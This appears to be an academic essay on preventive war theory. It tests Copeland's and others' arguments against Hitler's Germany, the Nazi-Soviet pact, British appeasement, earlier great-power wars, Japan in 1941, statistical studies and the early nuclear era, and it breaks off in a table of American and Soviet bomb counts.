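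But Hitler gave other reasons in the same memorandum. He presented Bolshevism as a tool of a Jewish conspiracy, a belief he could not have drawn from any forecast of military power. He also wrote that Germany was overpopulated, could not feed itself and would ultimately need more living space. Maiolo thinks admiration for the Soviet way of arming inspired the plan more than fear of Soviet arms did, though Hitler could have felt both. Hitler also had a practical reason to stress the Soviet danger. Bankers and industrialists wanted slower rearmament and more exports, and he could cite the Red Army's growth to argue against them.

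Copeland bases his argument on the generals' views as well as Hitler's. He argues that army leaders supported expansion for strategic reasons, whatever they thought of Hitler's racial theories. If he is right, Germany might have gone to war even under a different leader.

The army's plans did go back further than Hitler's government. The historian Knox, in *Germany, Adolf Hitler, and the Second World War*, says that from the early 1920s the general staff secretly aimed for 102 divisions, or roughly four million men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000. He thinks its officers wanted a war of revenge from the beginning. But in those years they also worked with Soviet Russia to build and test weapons that the treaty banned. They may have thought the Soviets too weak to be dangerous yet, but their plans for a big war did not begin with a fear of Soviet growth.

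When senior officers objected to Hitler's plans in 1937 and 1938, they mainly worried about the West. In May 1938 General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army staff, warned that Germany's economic position was worse than in 1917–18 and that it could not win a long war. Some officers plotted that September to overthrow Hitler if he started a war over Czechoslovakia. Copeland can reply that these men disagreed with Hitler more about timing and risk than about aims, since Beck accepted that Germany needed more space. But because these officers thought Germany would lose a war, their views are weak evidence that it had to fight before its lead disappeared.

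### Fear of British and French rearmament

Hitler met his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces on 5 November 1937. Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler's military adjutant, wrote an account of the meeting known as the Hossbach memorandum. By this account, Hitler said that Germany must solve its problem of living space by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that its position could only get worse. He argued that its weapons would become obsolete, its leaders would be older, and the rest of the world would have rearmed.

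This reasoning is clearly preventive, but the Soviet Union is nearly absent from it. Hitler named Britain and France as the two main obstacles. He mentioned Russia mostly as a power that might intervene, and doubted that it would because it also had to worry about Japan. If fear of Soviet growth had been his main reason for war, he would probably have said more about it when he explained to his closest military advisers why Germany could not wait.

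Historians disagree about how seriously to take the memorandum. Hogrefe (2011), in *Nazi aggression*, points out that Hossbach wrote it from memory five days later, and that nobody was supposed to take minutes. A. J. P. Taylor, the British historian who argued that Hitler mostly improvised, thought Hitler was ranting to avoid a discussion of steel shortages. Hugh Trevor-Roper thought the document confirmed a plan for war that Hitler had held since the 1920s. Taylor was right that events did not follow the scenarios Hitler described, but the memorandum can still be good evidence of when Hitler thought Germany's chances would be best.

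Hitler set a shorter deadline in his speech to his commanders on 22 August 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland. According to *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, he said that the favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three years: "Therefore, better a conflict now". He said Britain had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, could send at most three divisions to the Continent, and would not have a much stronger navy before 1941 or 1942. He added that Britain was still vulnerable from the air, that this could change in two or three years, and that Britain wanted to delay the war for about that long.

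Hitler told the commanders that Germany had to strike or face "certain annihilation sooner or later". In his 1936 memorandum, he had expected annihilation to come from the Soviet Union. By August 1939 he was about to sign a treaty with Stalin, and he told the generals that the East would supply Germany with grain, cattle, coal, lead and zinc. His only fear was that "some swine or other" would propose mediation at the last moment. A German official had reportedly voiced a similar fear in July 1914.

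The speech calls for some caution because Hitler was trying to reassure generals nervous about a war with Britain and France. This may be why he told them that British rearmament was mostly propaganda and that the West would probably stay out. But he had less reason to invent the warning that Germany's advantage was temporary, and other evidence supports it. Knox thinks Hitler was right to see Germany's edge in combat power as a "wasting asset".

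Some of Hitler's reasons had nothing to do with the balance of power. He told his commanders that no future German leader would have his authority and that a criminal or a lunatic might kill him at any time. Mussolini might also die, leaving Italy's loyalty in doubt. If Hitler had trusted his successors, the risk of his own death would have given Germany no reason to hurry. A ruler this impatient may attack early even if his country is still rising.

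### Fear of running out of resources

Hitler also told the commanders that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years. Germany had to import much of its iron ore and oil, and export to pay for them. Maiolo describes how this limited rearmament, because steel sold abroad to earn foreign currency could not go into tanks. Hermann Göring, who ran the Four-Year Plan, admitted in early 1937 that rearmament had reached a "plateau". After the Munich agreement of September 1938, Hitler ordered huge increases for all three armed services. By the following spring he could see that the economy would not deliver them.

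The economic historian Adam Tooze estimates that the military's share of Germany's national output rose from under 1 percent in 1933 to almost 20 percent in 1938. German leaders before 1914 had spent a far smaller share, so they could raise military spending much more in response to a rival's growth. By 1939 Germany had little capacity left to do so. Tooze also finds that Germany's enemies were even richer relative to Germany than most experts of the time realized.

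But this economic deadline applied only to a government determined to keep arming. The bankers and industrialists thought of rearmament as temporary. If Hitler had cut the arms budget, Germany could have exported more and imported what it needed. It would have lost its military lead, but economic collapse was not inevitable.

Much the same is true of the fear of British and French rearmament. Worldwide arms spending tripled between 1933 and 1936, and Maiolo blames German rearmament for starting the arms race in Europe. Hitler had assumed his neighbours would do little while Germany pulled ahead, but even Léon Blum, a French prime minister who had promised disarmament talks, launched the largest peacetime build-up in French history.

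Suppose Germany has 100 units of modern weapons and can add 5 a year, while its opponents have 80 and can add 20. The opponents will overtake Germany in sixteen months. Germany's leaders would be right to expect decline and might well prefer to fight at once. But the opponents began to arm because Germany had done so, so if Germany had armed more slowly, it would have faced a much weaker coalition.

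This makes the three fears quite different as causes of war:

| Fear | When the danger would arrive | Could Germany have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet growth | Over ten to twenty years | Hardly, since Soviet industrialization began before Hitler took power |
| British and French rearmament | In two or three years | Largely, by arming less and threatening no one |
| Economic limits | In a few years | Largely, by cutting the arms budget |

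Copeland's theory fits the 1939 attack only if Germany's main fear was Soviet growth, because nothing else could have made German decline look deep and nearly irreversible. In his terms, losing a lead in an arms race is a mere power oscillation. Yet fear of Western rearmament best explains why Germany attacked in 1939 and not later. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States were all arming faster after Munich, but Hitler talked to his commanders about British guns and ships.

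The British did not feel that they were winning the arms race. In September 1938 Sir John Simon, who ran the Treasury, said that Britain could not compete with Germany "unless we turned ourselves into a different kind of nation". Maiolo thinks that Britain and its partners nevertheless armed early enough and had the resources to win. In his view, deterrence failed in 1939 partly because their rearmament was succeeding. Hitler had backed away from a general war over Czechoslovakia in 1938, but a year later he expected to be weaker if he waited, so the threat of a general war deterred him less.

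### Did decline give Hitler his aim or only his timing?

A leader who wants conquest for its own sake will still prefer to attack while he is strong. Suppose Germany has a 40 percent chance of winning a war in 1939 and a 20 percent chance in 1943, and its leaders value victory at 1 and defeat at 0. Leaders who are content with their present borders might value peace at 0.6, so they wouldn't fight in either year. If, like the government Copeland describes, they came to believe that a stronger Soviet Union would probably attack them later, they might value peace at only 0.3, and they would fight in 1939.

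But leaders who think that peace without more land is worth only 0.1 would be willing to fight even in 1943. The expected decline gives them a good reason to attack in 1939 instead, but it isn't why they want a war. Both governments would attack in the same year and could tell their generals that time was running out, so we can't tell from the speech of August 1939 which kind Hitler led.

His earlier writings are more useful. In *Mein Kampf*, written in the mid-1920s, Hitler said that Germany should take land in Russia and the states bordering it. The Soviet Union was then poor and militarily weak, and Hitler described it as ripe for collapse. He wanted its land for German settlers long before it had the factories and tanks that might have frightened him. According to Knox, Hitler thought that race drove history and that Germany had too many people for its territory, and as early as 1921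 he imagined Britain helping to carve up Russia.

Alan Bullock, one of Hitler's biographers, thought that Hitler's aims stayed the same from *Mein Kampf* onwards while his methods were opportunistic. Hogrefe largely agrees. This view fits the evidence better than Taylor's view that Hitler improvised or the view that he followed a detailed plan. Fear of decline could still have strongly affected when Hitler acted. Bullock thought Hitler wanted a full-scale war with Britain and France by 1943 at the latest, before they had finished rearming, but not in 1939.

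In the Hossbach memorandum, Hitler also said that Germany should move before the 1943–45 deadline if domestic conflict paralysed France or if France was busy fighting someone else. In both cases, he would have attacked because a rival had become weaker. He saw a French civil war as a chance to take Czechoslovakia, whereas a leader concerned only about his country's security should have felt less pressure to fight.

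Hitler also showed little interest in peaceful ways to make Germany safer. In November 1937 Lord Halifax, soon to be British foreign secretary, told him that "peaceful evolution" could settle Germany's claims on Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Britain repeatedly offered security guarantees, limits on armaments and economic concessions. At Munich it helped to hand Germany the Czech borderlands without a fight. Maiolo and Knox report that Hitler resented the outcome because he had wanted a war. Copeland might correctly answer that no British concession could have slowed Soviet growth, but most of these offers would have reduced the danger from the West, which Hitler talked about most in 1937 and 1939.

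Germany's conduct in the territory it conquered also supports the ideological explanation. Knox describes the occupation of Poland as a trial run for a race war against Jews and Slavs. Germany began mass murder behind the front as soon as it invaded the Soviet Union, and had killed about six million Jews by the end of the war. None of this made Germany more secure. Copeland can attribute the genocide to Nazi ideology and the war itself to the balance of power, but the two are hard to separate because Hitler wanted the land partly so that he could remove the people living on it.

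Copeland has a better reply about the land itself, since a government worried about potential power would also have wanted Ukraine. Ukraine had grain, coal and iron, and the British blockade of the First World War had left Germans hungry. In an account published in 1960, Carl Burckhardt, who had been the League of Nations' commissioner in Danzig, said Hitler told him in August 1939 that he needed Ukraine so that no one could starve Germany again, though some historians doubt this account. Security and living space could both lead to the same war aim, so we can't tell which motive Germany had from where it attacked alone.

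Tooze's account combines the two motives differently. *Did Economics Cause World War II?* (Gordon, 2008), a review of his work, explains that Tooze traces the attack on the Soviet Union to Hitler's obsession with Germany's shortage of land compared with the United States and the British Empire. This is a fear about potential power, much as Copeland's theory requires. But Germany looked small mainly beside America and Britain, while Hitler hoped to find the land in the Soviet Union. By 1928 he had concluded that the United States would be Germany's final opponent. On this account, Germany attacked the Soviet Union to avoid falling behind America and Britain.

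Judging by *Mein Kampf* and the Hossbach memorandum, Hitler would have attacked even if the Soviet Union had stopped growing in 1930, though he might have taken more time to prepare. Copeland's theory implies that Germany would have had much less reason to fight in that case. We know less about what another German government would have done. Maiolo thinks even a military dictatorship would have broken any disarmament agreement, and the army's plans suggest that it would have tried to recover land from Poland. But Beck and others were unwilling to risk a general war in 1938, so they probably would not have started one a year later without Hitler.

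There is therefore strong evidence that Hitler had a preventive motive in Levy's sense, because he thought Germany's chances would get worse and this made him more willing to risk a general war in 1939. But the evidence that decline gave him his reason for conquest is weak. Organski's dissatisfied challenger describes him better in some ways, since he rejected the postwar settlement entirely and boasted in the August speech of having made a start on destroying England's hegemony. Organski's theory doesn't fit perfectly either, because Hitler had spent years hoping for an alliance with Britain, the leader of the order that, on this theory, he was attacking.

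### Why sign a pact with the Soviet Union?

On the night of 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact and secretly agreed to divide Poland and much of eastern Europe between them. If German leaders feared Soviet growth above all, it seems strange that they gave the Soviet Union more territory.

One answer is that Hitler never meant to keep the pact. Burckhardt also reported him saying that everything he did was directed against Russia, and that if the West failed to understand this he would come to terms with Moscow, defeat the West and then turn east. Germany had fought on two fronts in the First World War and lost. A declining state surrounded by rivals has good reason to fight them one at a time, and Copeland's theory allows for this. In November 1939 Hitler told his commanders that the Soviet army would be of little value for another year or two, which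 gave him time to defeat France first.

Another reason was that the Soviet Union could replace by land many of the imports that a British naval blockade could cut off. According to Knox, the Soviets supplied grain, iron and chrome ore, manganese, copper, nickel and rubber. In return, Stalin obtained German technology and equipment for his military build-up. This part of the bargain is harder for Copeland to explain, since Germany was helping the rival whose growth it supposedly feared. Hitler seems to have accepted this because the danger from Britain and France was more urgent.

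Stalin's decision fits Copeland's theory rather well, since the pact gave the Soviet Union, a rising state, more time while its rivals fought one another. Britain and France could offer only an alliance in which, as Knox points out, the Soviet Union would have done most of the fighting, while Hitler offered land and the prospect of a long war between the capitalist powers. Stalin told his subordinates that the pact was helping Germany somewhat and that "next time we'll urge on the other side". He was counting on the war in the west to last, but France collapsed in six weeks.

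The plan to fight one enemy at a time worked only because Germany beat France so quickly. Simple counts of troops and weapons give a very different picture from Kugler and Domke's estimates, which put Germany well ahead of Britain and France together. These are Maiolo's figures for May 1940:

| | Germany | Western allies |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 3 million | 4 million |
| Artillery pieces | 7,378 | 14,000 |
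| Tanks | 2,439 | 4,204 |
| Aircraft | 3,578 | 4,469 |

The allied totals include more than one great power, so Germany could still have been stronger than France or Britain alone, which is what Copeland requires. The totals also don't measure skill, and Knox credits the daring and expertise of the German army and air force. But Maiolo notes that many experts now attribute Germany's victory to luck and allied intelligence failures. Estimates of Germany's strength based on how well it fought may therefore exaggerate its lead before the fighting. Hitler and his generals did not act as if Germany had a safe lead. They thought they would get only one chance at an offensive in the west and would lose the war if it failed.

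A preventive motive against the Soviet Union is easier to find in 1941. By then the Soviet Union was speeding up its rearmament, and Germany depended more and more on Soviet supplies. Maiolo says that Hitler wanted to defeat the Soviet Union before Britain and the United States could send huge bomber fleets over Germany. But fear was only part of the reason for the invasion. Hitler and the army expected to win quickly, partly because they looked down on Slavs, and Hitler had wanted this conquest since the 1920s.

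### Why didn't Britain and France strike first?

France in 1933 looked a lot like the state that Copeland expects to start a preventive war. Its army was far stronger than Germany's, which was still close to the limit of 100,000 men. But Germany had a larger industrial economy and three men of military age for every two in France, so France could expect to fall behind once Germany rearmed. A few days after taking office, Hitler told his generals that rearmament would be the most dangerous period, because if France had real statesmen it would attack before Germany was ready.

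Hitler behaved as Copeland would expect of a leader whose state was rising. He made frequent speeches about peace and signed agreements with individual neighbours while Germany armed. When he sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, breaking the treaties that had demilitarized it, neither Britain nor France used force.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany mainly to gain time to rearm, whereas the usual explanation for its restraint is that its leaders naively hoped to satisfy Hitler. They define appeasement as a policy of sustained, one-sided concessions to avoid war at least in the short term. A state may hope to remove its rival's grievances for good, concentrate on a greater threat, or gain time to rearm. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual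 war. By the Rhineland crisis, these leaders believed that Germany was already ahead and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade.

If that is right, Britain in 1936 had no motive for a preventive war, because it expected its position to improve. If its leaders thought they had a 45 percent chance of winning in 1936 and a 65 percent chance in 1940, they would have been foolish to fight early, even if they were sure that war was coming. Ripsman and Levy's account also helps explain Hitler's hurry in 1939, since he wanted to forestall the shift in power that Britain was waiting for.

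The belief that Germany was ahead may have been mistaken. Knox thinks Germany would certainly have lost a war in September 1938, when its army had less than half the striking power it would have by mid-1939. He argues that British military advisers were far too pessimistic and that Germany made better use of the time after Munich than Britain did. He also disagrees with Ripsman and Levy about what British leaders wanted. In his account, Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister from 1937, believed that diplomacy could remove Germany's grievances.

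Chamberlain's choice of weapons is ambiguous. He blocked the expansion of the army until 1939, which seems a poor way to prepare for a war on the Continent. But Maiolo says Chamberlain had backed a large air force from the start, hoping it would deter Hitler and bring him to the negotiating table. Chamberlain could have been buying time while hoping he would never need to fight. Other ministers may have been less hopeful, so Ripsman and Levy's explanation could be right about the government's general strategy even if it is wrong about him.

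Their argument also applies less to 1933–35, when Germany was still weak. France had the most to fear then but would not act without Britain, and British governments were pressing France to disarm. Many in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had been unfair and that arms races and alliances had caused the last war, so they would not have seen German rearmament as a good reason to start another. France had also withdrawn its last troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years earlier than the treaty required, which made any later intervention harder.

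The political scientist Scott Silverstone gives another reason for Britain's restraint in 1936. He argues that leaders considering preventive war also think about the order that will follow it. British leaders feared that military action would not solve their security problem and would leave Europe with an unstable settlement that many people considered illegitimate. They had the example of 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, to force Germany to pay reparations. The Germans responded with passive resistance, and the occupiers eventually withdrew. An invasion in 1936 might have driven German troops out of the Rhineland, but Germany would have kept its factories and larger population and gained a new grievance.

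This is a serious problem for the simple bargaining models, in which the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. In the two-period example based on Fearon's model, war today was worth 1.5 to the declining state and peace at most 1.3. If victory instead secures only today's prize, and the rival then recovers and demands the same terms tomorrow as it would have without a war, war today is worth only 0.94 and the declining state should prefer peace. To make a preventive war worthwhile, the British would have needed a way to keep Germany weak after winning. The Allies did occupy and divide the country in 1945, but only after a war that had killed tens of millions of people, and hardly anyone in Britain would have supported such a settlement in 1936.

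## What does the wider record of wars show?

Germany had a preventive motive before both world wars, but two wars begun by one country can't show how often fear of decline leads to war. A list of wars leaves out every decline that ended peacefully. If nine out of a hundred great powers in deep decline started major wars, a historian who studied only those nine wars would find that a declining power started every one, even though only 9 percent of declining powers did so.

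Power is also relative, so in a system of five great powers, all but the fastest-growing one are declining compared with at least one other. If attackers were chosen at random, each would have a four-in-five chance of counting as declining, and there would be about a one-in-four chance that the attackers in six different wars all did.

Copeland's theory makes a prediction that is much less likely to hold by chance. In a multipolar system, the attacker must also have a marked military lead, which at most one state in five can have. Six wars that all met this condition would be strong evidence that military rank matters, though classical realists would expect that too. The strength of the evidence therefore depends a good deal on how closely each attacker in his sample fits the description.

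### Seven wars before 1900

Copeland says that a declining great power brought on each of seven major wars before 1900. Three took place in bipolar systems: the Peloponnesian War between Sparta and Athens, the Second Punic War between Carthage and Rome, and the wars between France and the Habsburgs in the early sixteenth century. The other four are the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars.

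Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, explains some of the same wars differently. He thinks the most aggressive states are rising powers that want recognition and dominant powers that want hegemony. His examples of dominant powers include France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars. He agrees with Copeland that very strong states started these wars, but he blames their leaders' hubris. Comparing states' military strength can't settle that disagreement, since a ruler in the same position may attack out of either pride or fear.

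The Peloponnesian War seems to fit Copeland's theory well. Greece had two leading powers of roughly equal strength, and Sparta invaded Athenian territory in 431 BC. Thucydides wrote that the Spartans voted for war more because they feared the further growth of Athens than because their allies had persuaded them. Athens had offered arbitration, as the existing peace treaty required, but Sparta refused.

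But not all Spartans thought that waiting would weaken them. Archidamus, one of their two kings, advised them to spend two or three years collecting money and ships before they fought. If he was right, Sparta could have slowed or reversed its decline, and Copeland would expect it to try that first. Sparta also had to worry about its allies, because Corinth, which had the best fleet on Sparta's side, threatened to look for other allies if Sparta did nothing. Most of what we know about the Spartan debate comes from Thucydides, an Athenian who admitted that he wrote the speeches partly according to what he thought each occasion called for.

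The Seven Years' War is a harder case. Van Evera's *Great Wars of European History*, a set of lecture notes, lists it as two wars, one between Britain and France and one in which Prussia fought Austria, Russia and France. Prussia opened the second by invading Saxony in 1756, and Levy thinks fear of a worse war later was an important reason. But Prussia had only about four million people, while each of its three main enemies had several times as many. Prussia had an excellent army but hardly the marked military lead that Copeland's theory requires. Frederick the Great also had reports that Austria and Russia planned to attack him the following year, which makes his invasion partly preemptive.

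Van Evera describes the continental war as Austria's attempt to recover Silesia, a rich province that Prussia had seized in 1740. This doesn't help Copeland much either. Austria had been reforming its army and had just gained France as an ally, so its prospects were improving. One could still call Austria a declining power, because it had grown weaker relative to Prussia since 1740, or a dissatisfied one, because it wanted Silesia back. Since Austria fits both descriptions, the case gives little support to either theory.

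### Why did Japan attack a stronger state in 1941?

Levy calls Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 an important exception to the rule that weak states rarely start preventive wars. The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet's strength to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in 1941 to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

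Japan was also running out of oil, most of which it bought from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off the oil supply. Japan's navy had enough in storage for perhaps two years. Copeland traces the danger back to the trade barriers that other countries raised during the Depression.

Japan's leaders planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of Pacific islands, and wear the Americans down until they accepted a settlement. They didn't hope to conquer the United States, so they needed only a temporary advantage in the western Pacific, which they had in 1941 and would soon lose. Copeland's measure of overall military strength doesn't capture this kind of temporary, regional advantage.

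The bargaining models suggest that a weak declining state should seldom need to fight, because its stronger rival has so much to offer. The United States had much to offer Japan, but it wanted Japan to withdraw from China in return, and the Japanese army refused. Suppose that Japanese leaders gave their plan a 20 percent chance of success in 1941 and 5 percent two years later, and valued success at 1 and defeat at 0. They would attack in 1941 only if they valued peace on American terms at less than 0.2. A government that cared less about keeping its conquests in China might have valued such a peace at 0.5, and would have accepted it despite the same decline.

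Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, has argued that Japan's decision was rational, contrary to the usual view. Levy presents it as a good example of leaders taking a large risk because every option looked like a loss. These views are closer than they sound, because a poor gamble can be rational if the alternative is bad enough. Japan's leaders were largely responsible for how bad the alternative seemed.

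### What do the statistical tests find?

Statistical studies can include the peaceful cases that a list of wars leaves out. Organski and Kugler, in *The War Ledger*, tested power transition theory by comparing pairs of contenders for world leadership between 1860 and 1975, in periods of roughly twenty years. They measured strength by gross national product. War followed in five of the ten cases where one state was overtaking the other, and in none of the ten where neither was.

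The count suggests that overtaking makes war more likely but not certain. It can't separate Organski's theory from Copeland's, because whenever one state overtakes another, the other declines, and the count doesn't show which of them attacked or why. Twenty cases are also very few, and pairs that fought in the same world war aren't independent.

To test their model statistically, Kim and Morrow also counted each side's allies, as Kim had done in reworking Organski's argument. Declining powers tend to look for allies, so a rising state may pass its rival in national strength years before it passes the rival and its allies combined. A researcher who compares only the two states may therefore date the transition too early and wrongly conclude that the war came after it.

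In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) found no consistent link between the preventive motive and war, although the motive was often present when wars broke out. Both findings can be true. For example, if a state were in decline in 60 percent of wars and 60 percent of peaceful years, decline would be present in most wars but would not help predict them.

Lemke found no consistent effect even among pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. This weakens Henripin's objection that few of Lemke's pairs included a leading state and its challenger.

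A better objection concerns how researchers measure power. Levy points out that the usual statistics track the size of armies, economies and populations, which change gradually, but miss sudden jumps such as the completion of a railway or a breakthrough in weapons. In 1904 Japan feared Russia's new railway, its growing Pacific fleet and its fortification of Port Arthur, little of which would appear in a single index of national strength. States also fear different things in the same rival, as when France in the mid-1930s worried most about the German army while Britain worried about the German air force. Levy therefore recommends testing several measures of power separately.

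Leaders also act on the power they expect states to have, which may differ from the power later recorded. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that the more likely a state was to win a future war, the more likely another state was to start a war against it now.

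Bell and Johnson's finding is the best statistical evidence that fear of decline leads to war, because it bears on who attacks. Followers of Organski would expect states with growing power to attack, but Bell and Johnson found that other states tend to attack them. However, a computed forecast of power may differ from what a government believed at the time. The finding also concerns wars between pairs of states in general, so it supports Levy's claim about a preventive motive better than Copeland's claim about how major wars begin.

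*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) may help explain why the effect is so uneven. It adds a bond market to the standard bargaining model. A rising state sometimes can't compensate its rival because most of its wealth lies in the future, but it may be able to borrow against that wealth. In the two-period example based on Fearon's model, peace was worth at most 1.3 to the declining state and war 1.5. If the rising state borrows 0.2 and hands that over as well, the declining state no longer gains from fighting. The rising state still does better than it would in a war if it pays less than 100 percent interest, or about 7 percent a year over ten years.

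The study extends Lemke's data on the major powers and finds that war is more likely when government borrowing costs are higher. In the model, extreme but unlikely shifts in power are more dangerous than moderate, likely ones. A test that averages over all power shifts and all borrowing costs could easily miss these effects.

These studies leave Copeland's own theory mostly untested. A proper test would need to cover every state that held a marked military lead in a multipolar system, or rough equality in a bipolar one, and to include evidence of how deep and inevitable its leaders thought the country's decline was. There are few such states, and historians can establish what their leaders believed only by reading the documents case by case.

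### Do democracies start preventive wars?

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, thought that realists had overlooked a state's form of government. He surveyed the historical record, studied several cases in depth, and found that leaders of declining authoritarian states had usually preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Democracies had instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on whether the challenger was also a democracy. He didn't claim that authoritarian states always attack. France under Napoleon III stayed out of the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, although the winner was likely to unite much of Germany.

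There are good reasons to expect some difference between democracies and authoritarian states. Voters may refuse to fight over a danger that is years away, and Levy cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat. Democratic leaders may even find it hard to prepare for war. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that calling for rearmament would certainly have lost him an election.

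Levy nevertheless considers Schweller's claim too strong. Israel, for example, was a democracy when it attacked Egypt in 1956, partly out of fear of decline. The Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* overlooked this case in February 2003 when it described the coming invasion of Iraq as the first preventive war by a democracy. The United States launched that war half a century after President Truman had called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", a remark quoted in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*.

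Schweller can answer the Iraqi example, because he argued only that democracies avoid preventive wars against strong opponents, and Iraq was very weak compared with the United States. Egypt in 1956 is harder to dismiss as weak, since it had many times Israel's population. He could say that neither was a great power, but this narrows his claim to a small number of cases, in which peace could be due to chance. If declining democracies and autocracies both attacked 30 percent of the time, five declining democracies would all stay at peace about 17 percent of the time. The main democratic great powers, Britain and the United States, were also protected by the sea, which gave them less reason to strike early whatever their voters thought.

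### Does a quick-war plan make the difference?

In *Power Shifts, Strategy and War*, the South Korean political scientist Dong Sun Lee looks for the explanation in military planning. Lee divides declining states into those with a manoeuvre strategy, which aims for a quick victory through movement and surprise, and those with an attrition strategy, which aims to wear the enemy down. Leaders who plan for a quick victory can hope to stop their decline with losses they can bear. Those who expect years of attrition have much less reason to attack, because the war itself may exhaust them. Powell's model also supports this view.

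Lee's book covers fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries. His article *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* compares his theory with three others across twelve shifts between 1860 and 1945. Both samples include shifts that passed peacefully, which a list of wars would leave out. In the 1870s and 1880s, for instance, Russia was falling behind Germany but sought better relations instead of attacking. Germany had the Schlieffen Plan in 1914, and Japan had a plan to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941.

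The argument fits Japan well, since it could hardly have considered war without some hope of keeping it short. But a government may choose a manoeuvre strategy because it already wants to attack, which would make the strategy as much a result of the decision for war as a cause. Germany had worked on the Schlieffen Plan since 1905, when Russia was weak from its defeat by Japan and an attack would have been much easier. A plan for a quick war may have been necessary for Germany to attack in 1914, but it doesn't explain why Germany waited nine years.

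### How often do declining powers cut back instead?

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) avoided the problem of studying wars alone by starting with declines and looking at what followed. They asked how often great powers respond by "retrenching", or cutting their commitments to match their reduced means. They counted a decline whenever a great power lost its place in the ranking of economic output for at least five years, and found eighteen since 1870.

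According to their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen states retrenched, depending on how strictly one defines it. War broke out near the change of rank in between one and four cases. Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. The brief gives these averages for five-year periods:

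| | Declining great powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% (powers not in decline) |
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% (powers not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

Six of the fifteen retrenching states later recovered their former rank, while none of the states that didn't retrench did. This comparison may exaggerate the benefits of retrenchment, because a state with good prospects of recovery may also find it easier to cut back sensibly. The two scholars expanded their work into a 2018 book covering sixteen cases. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) reports that the book counts thirteen states that retrenched, two that kept their existing policies and one that tried to expand.

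These figures are very different from those in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, where three-quarters of the rivalries ended in war. The case file includes only challenges to a ruling power, while MacDonald and Parent count any change of rank among the great powers, including a fall from fourth place to fifth. Leaders have far less reason to fight over a change like that. Neither source gives a reliable estimate of the risk of war when a militarily dominant state expects to lose its lead.

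MacDonald and Parent also found that states in faster decline retrenched more and avoided disputes more, whereas Levy had expected a fast decline to make states more tempted to strike. Both could be right about different states. Leaders of a power that has already fallen behind may conclude from a rapid decline that they can't sustain a war, while leaders of a power that is still ahead may see their last chance to win one.

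In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American official, likes the argument about retrenchment but objects to the measure of decline behind it. He says the measure leaves out Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. Germany had not lost its economic rank, so the case that matters most to Copeland is missing from the data. The measure also records no decline for China during the Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions of people starved. A study of completed changes in rank will also miss any state that attacks early enough to prevent one.

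Zelikow would prefer a list of times when leaders seriously debated their country's decline, though scholars would argue about what belongs on it. He guesses that it might be three times as long and would still contain many examples of successful retrenchment, along with more aggressive responses. During the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. A few years later, after the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it reduced the dangers it faced by improving relations with the United States.

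One of the successes also shows why one state's peaceful adjustment can alarm another. After Japan defeated it in 1905, Russia reduced its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Its economy became the fourth largest in the world, its national income reached 97 percent of Britain's, and by 1912 its recovery had astonished Europe. Zelikow argues that this recovery made Russian ministers more willing to stand firm in the next Balkan crisis. It also led German leaders to fear that Russia would be too strong to defeat by 1917.

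## Did states strike rivals that were about to get the atomic bomb?

American leaders after 1945 could predict the loss of their lead more easily than German leaders in 1914, who had to guess Russia's future strength from its railways and army reforms. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union was working on one, and few people in Washington doubted that it would eventually succeed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, though these years should have been very dangerous if fear of losing a lead makes states attack. No state has since started a major war to keep a rival from getting the bomb, but several governments have bombed the nuclear programmes of weaker states.

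### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945 and only thirteen in 1947, according to the government's declassified count. They were stored unassembled, and a team of about forty people needed two days to put one together.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (later estimates) | Soviet bombs (American forecast of early 1950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | |
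| 1946 | 9 | 0 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 200 |

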